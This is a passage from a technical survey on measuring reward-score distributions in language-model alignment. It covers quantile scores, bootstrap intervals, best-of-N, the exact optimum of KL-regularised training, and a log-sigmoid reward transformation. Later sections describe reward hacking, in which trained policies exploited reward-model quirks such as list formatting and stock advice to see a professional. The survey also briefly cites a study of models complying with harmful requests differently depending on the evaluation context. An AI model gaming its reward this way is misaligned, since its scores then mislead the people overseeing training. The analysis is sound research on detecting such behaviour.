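A value of 0.9 means that the response scores higher than 90% of the responses the reference policy would produce. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the calibrated reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trains policies on an almost identical quantile reward. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) calls it the CDF transformation, after the cumulative distribution function, and uses it to decide whether a second batch of samples is worth the wait. That decision requires a common scale because subtracting waiting time from a raw reward makes no sense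 when the reward's units change with the prompt.

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves q unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. This answers the objection of Gui and colleagues that preference judgements identify a reward only up to such a transformation. If there are no ties, the reference policy's quantile scores are uniform on every prompt and in the pool, so their density is a flat line. Any departure from that line in another policy's density shows how that policy differs from the reference.

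The mean quantile score is itself a win rate. For a fixed response y, q(x, y) is the average of the hard credit w(x, y, z) over the reference policy's responses z. Averaging again over the policy's own responses and over prompts gives

E[q(x, y)] = E[w(x, y, z)] = WR(π, π_ref)

A mean of 0.6 is therefore a hard win rate of 60% against the reference policy, where a win means a higher score from the reward model. Policies with the same win rate can have different distributions of q. One policy might have a quantile score of 0.05 on half of its responses and 0.95 on the other half, while another behaves like the reference policy. Both have a win rate of 50%, but the first produces far more bad responses.

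This correction discards the magnitudes of reward differences. A response that beats every reference response by 0.1 points has a quantile score of 1, and so does one that beats them all by 10. Similarly, a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one both have a quantile score of 0 if they fall below everything the reference policy produces. Quantile scores therefore saturate for individual responses, just as win rates saturate against a weak baseline.

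When scores take only a few values, how we count ties affects the quantile scores. Suppose a response either passes or fails a test, and half of the reference policy's responses pass. If ties count as half, a pass has a quantile score of 0.75 and a failure 0.25, so the reference policy's mean is 0.5, as a win rate against itself should be. Matrenok and colleagues use the share of reference responses that score no higher, so ties count in full. A pass then has a quantile score of 1 and a failure 0.5, and the mean is 0.75. The difference is negligible for continuous scores, and the researchers treat rewards with few possible values separately.

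There may be no reason to use quantiles for pass-or-fail rewards, and most users would rather know the pass rate. Jacobson and colleagues note that correctness is already comparable across prompts and that the quantile transformation turns it into performance relative to the policy being sampled. A correct answer has a quantile score of only 0.505 if the reference policy solves the problem 99% of the time, but 0.995 if it solves the problem 1% of the time.

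With preference rewards, the shape of the score distribution varies between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from a straight line, by amounts that varied between prompts. They describe the reward model as miscalibrated, which seems harsh, because Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds and have no reason to be evenly spaced. But the plots confirm that a one-point gain moves a response past many reference responses on one prompt and few on another.

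The table below shows which statistics stay the same after adding a constant to each prompt's scores, multiplying them by a factor, or applying an increasing function to them. The constant, factor and function may differ from prompt to prompt.

| Statistic | Adding C(x) | Multiplying by a(x) > 0 | Any strictly increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard win rate on the same prompts | Same | Same | Same |
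| Soft win rate on the same prompts | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Difference of mean scores on the same prompts | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Which policy has the higher mean on one prompt | Same | Same | Can change |
| Which policy has the higher median on one prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| Shape, quantiles and overlap of pooled raw scores | Change | Change | Change |
| Scores minus the reference median | Same | Change | Change |
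| Centred scores divided by the reference standard deviation | Same | Same | Change |
| Quantiles among reference responses | Same | Same | Same |

If the same factor applies to every prompt, the second change is harmless for most purposes. It changes only the units of mean differences and centred scores, and the overlap of the pooled densities stays the same.

The centred score is probably the best default for most comparisons of two policies under one reward model, because it keeps the size of each gap between scores. Quantiles are safer when the evaluator trusts only the order of the scores or wants to combine several reward models.

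### More prompts or more responses

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between many prompts and many responses to each. Suppose both policies give k responses to each of n prompts. The variance of the average gap between them is

(V_prompt + V_response / k) / n

where V_prompt measures how much the expected gap varies from prompt to prompt, and V_response measures how much a single gap varies on a fixed prompt because the policies sample their responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise.

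If V_prompt = 1, V_response = 4 and the budget is 1,000 responses per policy, sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.07, while sampling ten responses to each of 100 prompts gives 0.12. When new prompts require no extra resources, using them always estimates the mean at least as precisely as repeating prompts. On a fixed benchmark of 750 prompts, though, sampling ten responses per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error from 0.08 to 0.04, and further responses can't bring it below 0.037.

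Repeated sampling helps more when prediction noise is large relative to data noise. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models answer the same questions. The questions mostly tested correctness, so the ratio could differ for reward scores and is worth measuring on the evaluator's own data.

Pairing, or using the same prompts for both policies, is the easiest way to make the comparison more precise. In the earlier example, with prompt averages that vary by 3, responses that vary by 1 and a true gap of 0.1, the gap would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 770 shared prompts, compared with about 7,700 if each policy had separate prompts. Pairing helps less on tests with less variation between questions, but it works well with repeated sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates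 that a typical comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be statistically significant with neither technique, 8 points with either one, and between 2 and 4 with both.

He also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. In a paired analysis with one attempt per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap was 3.5 standard errors.

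Estimating the shape of a per-prompt distribution, unlike estimating an average, requires many responses to each prompt, even when there are many prompts, because one response per prompt gives no information about the spread within prompts. Balashankar and colleagues show that with K reference responses to a prompt, the estimated quantile score is within √(log(2/δ) / (2K)) of the true one for every possible response at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. They used K = 100, which guarantees an error of at most 0.14 with 95% probability. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with the same probability would take more than 18,000 reference responses per prompt.

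That bound is pessimistic for any single response, and much of the error averages out over prompts. The mean quantile score is unbiased even with K = 1, when each quantile is 0, ½ or 1 and the mean is an ordinary win rate. The histogram of quantile scores, however, needs a large K.

### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is the usual way to get a confidence interval for a median, a quantile or an overlap. The evaluator draws n prompts at random, with replacement, from the original n. She keeps every score for each drawn prompt, for both policies and for the reference responses, and recalculates the statistic. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

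She must resample whole prompts because responses to the same prompt are not independent. In the example with ten responses to each of 100 prompts, treating the 1,000 gaps as independent gives a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.12, which would make the interval 40% too narrow.

How much this matters varies by dataset. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, and the most common ranking of the models didn't change. By contrast, *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, cites a 2024 result by Miller that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

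Many responses to a few prompts are a poor substitute for more prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested an effect on harmful compliance using 84 responses to each of 20 prompts. The standard large-sample formula gave a p-value of 0.025, but a bootstrap over prompts gave 0.18. The estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, although in a few resamples harmful responses almost disappeared and the standard error became unstable. The paper's reliance on the smaller p-value is debatable because large-sample formulas are also unreliable with 20 independent units.

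A simple way to check the comparison procedure is to draw two separate samples from the same policy and compare them as if they came from different policies. The true difference is zero, so if the 95% intervals exclude zero much more often than 5% of the time, the procedure is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test and also resamples whole questions.

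Resampling prompts can't capture errors that all the scores share. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied pipelines with language-model judges, where results vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In his safety and ideology applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included it. More data made the intervals that ignored it less reliable, because they narrowed while the error in the estimate stayed the same. The choice of reward model presumably has a similar effect on score distributions. An interval from one reward model describes uncertainty about that model's scores, and an evaluator who wants to make a broader claim should repeat the comparison with other reward models.

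### Smoothed curves and rare failures

A density plot replaces each score with a small bell curve and adds the curves together:

f(s) = (1 / (n·h)) · Σ K((s − sᵢ) / h)

Here sᵢ are the n scores, K is usually the standard normal density, and the bandwidth h sets the width of each bell. A large bandwidth can hide a second peak. Suppose half of a policy's scores cluster around −1 and half around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Smoothing raises the variance of each cluster from 0.25 to 0.25 + h². An equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the peaks merge once h exceeds about 0.87.

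Too small a bandwidth turns chance clusters into peaks. For example, ten nearly identical refusals to one prompt can look like a distinct mode of failure. If a peak persists over a range of bandwidths and in most bootstrap resamples of the prompts, the evaluator should read the responses under it. In pooled raw scores, a second peak may appear only because there are two kinds of prompts whose scores are offset by different constants.

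Plotting software often chooses a bandwidth for each policy separately, from the spread and number of its scores, so two curves on the same plot may be smoothed by different amounts. Using one bandwidth for both is fairer. A plot of the cumulative distribution, which shows the share of scores below each value, needs no bandwidth. Quantile scores can't go below 0 or above 1, but smoothing spreads some of their density past those limits. The reference policy's flat density of 1 then falls to about one half at each end, so the policy seems to produce too few of its best and worst responses. A histogram avoids this distortion at the ends.

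A small sample gives imprecise estimates of the tails, however the scores are plotted. With 200 independent responses, the worst 5% is ten scores, and the sample's fifth percentile could easily lie anywhere from the second to the eighth percentile of the true distribution.

Rare failures may not appear in the sample. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 responses without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 responses without a failure. The bootstrap can't provide this bound, because every resample of a dataset without failures also has none, so its interval runs from zero to zero.

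The bound also holds only if the responses are independent. Three hundred responses might be ten answers to each of 30 prompts. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, the sample contains about 30 independent draws, and the upper bound is 10%.

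## How alignment should change a score distribution

With enough sampled responses, an evaluator can plot the score densities of the reference and trained policies. To interpret the difference, she needs to know what distribution successful training would have produced. For best-of-N and the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, that distribution on any one prompt follows from the reference policy's scores alone.

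### What can change in a density

The location is where the density sits, usually its mean or median. The spread is how far scores typically lie from the centre, and the standard deviation σ is the usual measure of it. Skewness measures asymmetry:

skewness = E[ ((s − μ) / σ)³ ]

where s is a score and μ the mean. It is zero for a symmetric density and negative when the lower tail is the longer one.

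Each tail can also change separately, which can be measured by the share of responses below a fixed low score or above a fixed high one. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the two tails are together, compared with a normal distribution. Its formula replaces the third power in skewness with the fourth and subtracts 3. Finally, a density can gain or lose peaks, for example when a policy stops giving one kind of answer.

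The mean score can rise while any of the other features gets worse. Overlaying two density plots shows all of these features in principle, but people are bad at judging horizontal gaps between sloping curves, and the curves almost coincide in the tails.

### The quantile-difference plot

A better picture for comparing two policies plots the gap between matching quantiles. Let Q(u) be the score that a share u of a policy's responses fall below. The plot shows

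D(u) = Q_π(u) − Q_ref(u)

for every u between 0 and 1. If the fifth percentile is −1.6 for the reference policy and −0.1 for the trained policy, then D(0.05) = 1.5.

Other fields have used this plot for years. *The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects*, a psychology paper, uses it under the name "shift function" to find out which part of a distribution an effect comes from. *Risk factors for childhood obesity* uses a closely related plot, the Tukey mean-difference plot, to examine whether a risk factor makes all children somewhat heavier or only the heaviest ones. The corresponding question in alignment is whether training improves all responses or mainly the worst.

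| Shape of D(u), from left to right | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Flat, above zero | Every quantile has gained the same amount |
| Falling, above zero | The worst scores have gained most, and the spread has shrunk |
| Rising, above zero | The best scores have gained most, and the spread has grown |
| Below zero at the left end only | The lower tail has got worse while the rest has improved |
| A hump in the middle | Responses have moved from a lower peak to a higher one |

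The average height of the plot is the difference between the two mean scores, so the plot shows which quantiles the mean gain came from. It also needs no bandwidth. But it compares scores at the same rank, so D(0.05) = 1.5 doesn't mean that any particular bad answer improved by 1.5 points. Like a pooled density, the plot makes sense only for scores on a common scale, either scores from one prompt or centred scores.

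### Best-of-N

Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt are continuous, with distribution function F(s) and density f(s). The best of N independent responses scores below s only if all N of them do, so

F_N(s) = F(s)^N

Differentiating the cumulative distribution function, F(s)^N, gives the density, N · F(s)^(N−1) · f(s). The quantile function at u is Q_ref(u^(1/N)). With N = 4, the median equals the reference policy's 84th percentile, because 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84. The fifth percentile equals the reference policy's 47th, because 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

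Best-of-N has a win rate of N / (N + 1) against the reference policy, whatever the shape of F. The N candidates and the response they compete against all come from the same distribution, so each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-N loses only when the competing response scores highest.

The usual formula for the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1) / N, is just as general. Best-of-N makes a response N · F^(N−1) times as probable as before, so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) · log F over the selected responses. For those responses, F has density N · u^(N−1) between 0 and 1, so log F averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

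Going from 4 samples to 64 raises the win rate from 80% to 98.5% and the divergence from 0.64 to 3.17.

Real responses are discrete, so two samples from a policy can be identical and tie. Beirami and colleagues bound the effect on the win rate. If no single response has a probability above δ, the win rate is within δ(N − 1)/2 of N / (N + 1). For N = 4 and δ = 1%, that is 1.5 percentage points. The formula N / (N + 1) fails if the reference policy always answers a question with the same word, because extra samples don't help and the win rate stays at 50%.

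Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which response wins, because selection uses only the order of the scores. KL-regularised training is sensitive to this scaling.

### The exact optimum of KL-regularised training

KL-regularised training maximises the mean score minus β times the divergence. To find the optimum, define a new policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the score:

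π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second can't be negative, so the maximum is at π = π*, the policy from which the DPO loss is derived. The prompt's arbitrary constant doesn't affect π* either, since adding it to every score multiplies Z and the numerator of π* by the same factor.

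Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. It multiplies the score density by exp(s/β) and rescales:

f_β(s) = f(s) · exp(s / β) / Z

If the reference scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the exponent becomes

−(s − μ)² / (2σ²) + s/β = −(s − μ − σ²/β)² / (2σ²) + a constant

This is another normal density with the same width, centred at μ + σ²/β. Its quantile-difference plot is a flat line at height σ²/β, and the divergence is σ² / (2β²).

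Doubling all the scores multiplies σ² by four. At the same β, the density then shifts by four times as many points on the new scale, which is twice as many standard deviations. Interpreting a value of β therefore requires knowing the scale of the reward model it was used with.

These formulas describe the exact optimum, which a trained network may not reach. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, observe that one set of weights must serve all prompts, which reduces accuracy on individual prompts. If a measured density differs from the tilt, the cause may be incomplete training rather than an error in the theory.

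### Two policies that both win 80%

Let the reference scores on a prompt be standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-4 wins 4/5 of comparisons with the reference policy. A tilt that moves the density by 1.19 wins Φ(1.19/√2) of them, which is also 80%. (Φ is the normal distribution function, and √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent scores.)

| | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilt |
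|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference policy | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean score | 0 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Share of responses below −1 | 15.9% | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| Share of responses above 3 | 0.13% | 0.54% | 3.5% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Out of a million responses each, best-of-4 produces about 630 that score below −1 and the tilted policy produces about 14,300, roughly 22 times as many. Yet their win rates are identical, and the tilted policy has the higher mean score. The gap is larger below −2, where the tilted policy puts 0.07% of its responses, over 2,600 times as many as best-of-4.

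Best-of-4 raises low scores more than the tilted policy does because it has four chances to avoid a bad answer. A response scoring below −1 reaches the user only if all four candidates score below −1, which has a probability of 0.159⁴. The tilted policy generates only one response, and it makes low scores less likely by moving the whole density up 1.19 points. Best-of-4 raises the fifth percentile by 1.58 points and the 95th by only 0.59, so its quantile-difference plot slopes down and crosses the tilt's flat line near the 28th percentile.

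At the same divergence, the tilt raises the mean score more than best-of-n does, but best-of-n has the higher win rate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if scores are normal, no policy with divergence K can raise the mean by more than σ√(2K), and the tilt reaches this limit. At best-of-4's divergence of 0.64, a tilt would raise the mean by 1.13 instead of 1.03, but its win rate would be slightly lower, at 78.7%.

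Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest win rate for a given divergence. This policy is also a tilt, but it uses each response's quantile among the reference responses, F(s), instead of its score s, and weights the response by exp(c·F(s)) for some constant c. Best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of this policy's at every N, so Gui and colleagues call best-of-N "essentially optimal".

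Two policies with nearly equal win rates and divergences can still have very different lower tails. By the formulas, the optimal policy reaches an 80% win rate at c ≈ 4.8, with a divergence of 0.62. In the standard normal example, 0.95% of its responses score below −1, which is 15 times as many as for best-of-4. The optimal policy keeps at least about 4% of the original probability of even the worst reference responses, whereas under best-of-4 that share falls to zero.

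The methods differ more in spread as N grows. Faria and Smith chose β so that the tilt's most likely score matched best-of-N's, then compared the two densities in simulations with 10,000 trials for each N. The peaks lined up, but best-of-N's density narrowed as N rose and the tilt's did not. The best of 1,000 standard normal scores has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 1 for the matching tilt.

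### From one prompt to many

If the scores on a single prompt are normally distributed, the tilt shifts their mean by σ²/β and leaves their standard deviation σ unchanged. A plot of centred scores from many prompts can still get wider, because σ, and therefore the shift, varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, with β = 1. Alignment shifts the density up by 0.25 on the first group and by 2.25 on the second, with win rates of 64% and 86% respectively. The standard deviation of the pooled centred scores rises from 1.12 to 1.50. The pooled density widens only because the policy improved by different amounts on the two groups, but an evaluator might think the policy has become erratic.

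Best-of-4 raises the mean score on every prompt by 1.03 of that prompt's own standard deviations and wins 80% of comparisons in both groups. The standard deviation of its pooled scores falls to 0.94.

KL-regularised training therefore changes the policy most on prompts where the reference policy's scores vary most. That makes sense if a wide spread reflects real differences in quality, but not if the reward model merely uses a wider scale for some kinds of prompt.

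### A reward that stops paying for excellence

Under the raw reward, one more point is worth the same to a response that is already excellent as to a terrible one. Wang and colleagues derive a replacement from a different statement of the goal. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt, whose score is r_ref. Alignment should then produce what the reference policy would say, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to

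π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

An exponent of 1/β on the probability makes the effect stronger or weaker. KL-regularised training with a utility u(x, y) in place of the score produces π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y) / β), up to rescaling. The two policies coincide if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, and the Bradley-Terry formula supplies that probability:

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

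where σ( ) is the sigmoid function again, not the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. The centring is essential, since a curved function of the raw score would depend on the prompt's arbitrary constant. In their tests, centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw reward.

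Their example has two responses that beat the reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the better one relative to the other by about 10. Annotators would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The transformation changes little for low-scoring responses. For two that beat the reference response with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, the factor is 11 with raw scores and 10 with transformed ones.

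The slope of u explains both results. It equals the probability that the response loses to the reference response, so it is close to 1 for terrible responses, ½ at r_ref and close to 0 for excellent ones. Far below r_ref, the policy behaves like an ordinary tilt. Far above it, the probabilities of all responses rise by nearly the same factor. The value of r_ref determines where the reward levels off. Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores as a default, but they used the score of a stock refusal when training for harmlessness.

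In the standard normal example, an 80% win rate requires β ≈ 0.45 with the transformed reward (r_ref at the 85th percentile) and β ≈ 0.84 with raw scores. The table gives the quantile differences for all three policies at that win rate.

| Gain over the reference policy at the | 5th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
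| Tilt on transformed scores | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Tilt on raw scores | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The transformed reward puts 0.6% of responses below −1, less than half as many as the raw reward, and 1.1% above 3, less than a third as many. The top of the distribution still rises, because the probability taken from bad responses moves to better ones. Wang and colleagues looked for the same narrowing in measured scores.

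The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the reference response with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The raw scores have the same sum for both responses, so a high score on one property can offset a low score on the other. If annotators judge the two properties independently, the sum of the transformed scores is the log-probability that a response is good on both. That probability is 1.8 times as high for the first response as for the second.

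### When the reference scores are not normal

The best-of-N formulas for win rate and divergence hold for any continuous score distribution. But the claim that tilting a distribution preserves its width holds only for normally distributed scores, and measured scores are often not normal.

Aouad and colleagues checked this on four prompts, which they chose without looking at the scores. The prompts concerned a scrolling script, a modal-logic agent, topics for motivational stories and questions for a railway recruitment exam. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 8,192 responses to each, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored them. For each prompt, Aouad and colleagues drew a normal Q–Q plot, which compares the sorted scores, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with the values expected from a normal distribution. The points departed from the diagonal, where normal scores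 would lie, particularly in the tails. Skewness was negative on all four prompts, from −0.22 to −0.75. The story prompt had the strongest skew and an excess kurtosis of 1.19. The lower tail of its scores was longer than a normal distribution's, so a normal approximation would underestimate how bad its worst responses were.

Four prompts are a small sample, but other work supports the same conclusion. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) plotted per-prompt scores for 12 combinations of language model and reward model, and found that most distributions were smooth, with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. With Qwen2.5-7B and the reward model ArmoRM, scores were skewed to the left on the vast majority of prompts. Scores for the same language model were much less skewed under the other two reward models, so the shape depends on the reward model as well as on the responses. *BEACON* (2025), which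 proposes a rule for when to stop sampling, reports roughly normal scores on some prompts and skew or outliers on others.

As the strength of the tilt, 1/β, increases from zero, the variance of the scores at first changes at a rate equal to their third central moment, which has the same sign as the skewness. A density with a long lower tail therefore narrows at first as it moves right, and one with a long upper tail widens.

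A gamma distribution with shape 8, flipped so that its long tail points down and rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has a skewness of −0.71. The β that raised the normal distribution's mean by 1.19 raises this one's by only 0.84. The standard deviation falls to 0.70, and the win rate is 75%. Best-of-4 gives the same standard deviation in the normal example, so an evaluator can't infer the alignment method from the width alone. If a distribution instead has an upper tail that falls off more slowly than any exponential, Z is infinite and the objective has no optimum. This matters when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

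A score distribution can have two peaks. Faria and Smith scored 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems and found that the scores for each problem formed two overlapping normal clusters. They suspect that Bradley-Terry training causes this by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. A simpler explanation for these prompts is that answers to maths problems are either right or wrong.

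On such a prompt, a tilt moves each cluster by σ²/β and shifts probability from the lower cluster to the upper. Suppose half of the scores cluster around −1 and half around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β = 1. Each cluster moves by only 0.25, but the upper one grows from 50% of responses to 88%. The mean rises by 1.01, and about three quarters of that comes from the shift in probability between clusters. Users would see the movement within clusters as better wording and the shift between them as more frequent correct answers. The quantile-difference plot has a hump, with a gain of 1.7 at the 25th percentile and 0.4 at the 90th.

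An evaluator can calculate the prediction directly from the reference scores, without assuming a shape for their distribution. To predict a tilt, she weights each sampled score s in proportion to exp(s/β). Aouad and colleagues used this method, with all 8,192 responses to each test prompt, to simulate KL-regularised training without training a policy. To predict best-of-N, she sorts the n scores in ascending order and gives the i-th a weight of (i/n)^N − ((i−1)/n)^N. Either set of weights gives a predicted density and quantile-difference plot to compare with the trained policy's.

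The prediction becomes unreliable when the policy has moved far, because a few high-scoring responses then get most of the weight. If scores are normally distributed, the effective number of responses after a tilt is about n · exp(−σ²/β²). With 8,192 responses, the effective number is about 2,000 after a shift of 1.19 standard deviations and about one after a shift of three.

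## What measured score distributions have shown

Wang and colleagues trained policies to test whether the log-sigmoid reward narrows the score distribution, as the theory predicts. Their experiment is still a good example to follow, because they compared policies that had moved equally far from the reference policy and centred the scores before plotting them. Later studies also plot "reward distributions", but some of the plots show other quantities, and some of the conclusions don't follow from the plots.

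### Raw and transformed rewards at equal divergence

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which each conversation has two possible replies and a human choice between them. They trained two small reward models (T5-base, with 220 million parameters) on half of the data, one for each property, and took prompts for PPO from the other half. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on the preferred helpful replies. They trained it separately on the raw reward and the transformed reward, with several values of β for each, and then picked one policy of each kind so that the two had roughly the same KL divergence.

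Using equal values of β would have made the comparison unfair. The transformed reward levels off, so it takes a smaller β to move the policy equally far. At the same β, the transformed-reward policy might have had fewer extreme scores just because it had moved less.

Both policies answered the same prompts, and the T5-base reward model scored the responses. With scores centred on the SFT median, the transformed-reward policy had fewer very low and very high scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The pattern held at other divergences. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller number of very low scores to less underfitting, meaning that training left fewer prompts unimproved. They attribute the smaller number of very high scores to less reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

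The histograms show that the transformed-reward policy produced fewer responses that T5-base scored far below the SFT median. It is harder to tell whether this reflects less underfitting, because a pooled histogram can't distinguish consistently bad answers to a few prompts from occasional bad answers to every prompt. Plotting the median score for each prompt would distinguish them.

The explanation for the high scores needs evidence beyond the plot. T5-base supplied both the training reward and the plotted scores, and the transformed reward barely increases once a score is far above the reference. Successful training would therefore produce fewer very high scores even if all of them had been deserved.

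Some of that evidence came from two outside judges: T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a medium-sized PaLM 2 model that saw each pair of responses in both orders. With T5-XXL, a response counted as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile of the SFT scores for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness, which kept the win rates from saturating. Under both judges, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every divergence. In theory, the optimal policy for the raw reward has the highest mean training score possible at a given divergence, so the judges probably favoured the policies with the lower training scores.

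### What the high scores contained

Wang and colleagues also looked for patterns in the text of the responses. For helpfulness, they counted responses formatted as lists, a pattern that Eisenstein and colleagues had already noticed in policies trained on raw rewards. For harmlessness, they first had to find a pattern to count. As the raw-reward policy moved away from the SFT model, it began to give similar answers to different questions. Wang and colleagues ran an automatic topic search on its responses at a divergence of about 14 and found one dominant theme, advice to talk to a professional. They then counted responses that contained any of seven words, including "therapist", "doctor", "lawyer" and "police".

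The raw-reward policies exploited both habits, and the transformed-reward policies did so much less. This is better evidence of reward hacking than the histogram, because it links the scores to something a reader can check. But advice to see a doctor is sometimes right, and a word count doesn't separate those cases from the rest. The search for topics also covered only the raw-reward policy, so it would have missed any new habit of the transformed-reward policy. That policy's harmlessness reward levelled off at the score of a stock refusal, so counting its refusals would be a way to check for one.

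Another plot grouped the responses into 20 bins by T5-base score and showed the T5-XXL scores in each bin. The transformed reward reduced overoptimisation most clearly in the bins with the highest T5-base scores. T5-XXL was trained on the same human choices as T5-base, though, so the two may share some mistakes.

### Two scores for each response

A policy can become more harmless by becoming less helpful, and separate densities for the two scores may not show this. Suppose half of a policy's responses score +2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, and the other half score −1 and +2. Half of a second policy's responses score +2 on both properties, and the other half score −1 on both. The two policies have identical separate densities, but only the second improves on both properties at once, in half of its responses.

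Wang and colleagues therefore plotted the joint density, with centred helpfulness on one axis and centred harmlessness on the other. A policy trained on a weighted sum of raw rewards often produced responses with one score much higher than the other. With the sum of transformed rewards, the two scores were more often similar. The same difference appeared in best-of-191 sampling and in PPO at a divergence of about 14. (Best-of-191 has a divergence of at most 4.3, so the plots allow a fair comparison of the two rewards within each method but not of the two methods.)

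The overall shapes of the score distributions differed between the methods. Best-of-N selects from the SFT model's responses, among which those that score higher on helpfulness tend to score lower on harmlessness. PPO can shift the model towards responses that score well on both.

Here the paper's interpretation follows directly from the plot, because its claim is about the balance between the two scores. The transformed sum also had a higher win rate in this experiment, where a response counted as a win only if it beat the SFT median on both properties.

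### Rewards of text that the policy did not write

In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce CRPO, a training method that uses preferences between English responses to improve a model in another language. For each prompt in the target language, CRPO ranks four responses: the preferred one in that language, the preferred one in English, the rejected one in that language and the rejected one in English. The researchers trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five languages, using 3,000 translated prompts per language and holding out 10% for testing.

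For Llama-3-8B, Lee and colleagues plot the rewards of preferred and rejected responses separately. CRPO raised the rewards of preferred responses more than SFT combined with DPO did, while the two methods changed the rewards of rejected responses by similar amounts. Lee and colleagues conclude that CRPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected rewards mainly by promoting good responses. A plot of the gap alone could not have supported that conclusion, because suppressing the rejected responses would also widen it.

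However, the responses in these plots come from the held-out dataset. The reward also appears to be the implicit one from the DPO loss, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed a text's probability. A 200-token response with a geometric mean probability of 0.3 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. If training makes it 500 million times as probable, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 2, a large gain on this scale, but the policy will still never produce it. The plots are therefore evidence about which texts became more probable, not about whether users would get better answers.

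*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same distinction for alignment audits. Users see responses drawn from the model's own distribution, whereas most alignment benchmarks use responses from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues used a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score the text their models generated, but they report only mean scores.

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with three methods and many hyperparameter settings. Each point in their "performance distribution" is one training run, so a narrow curve means that a method works about equally well at most settings. It doesn't measure how consistent the responses are.

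### A narrow box plot of fifty answers

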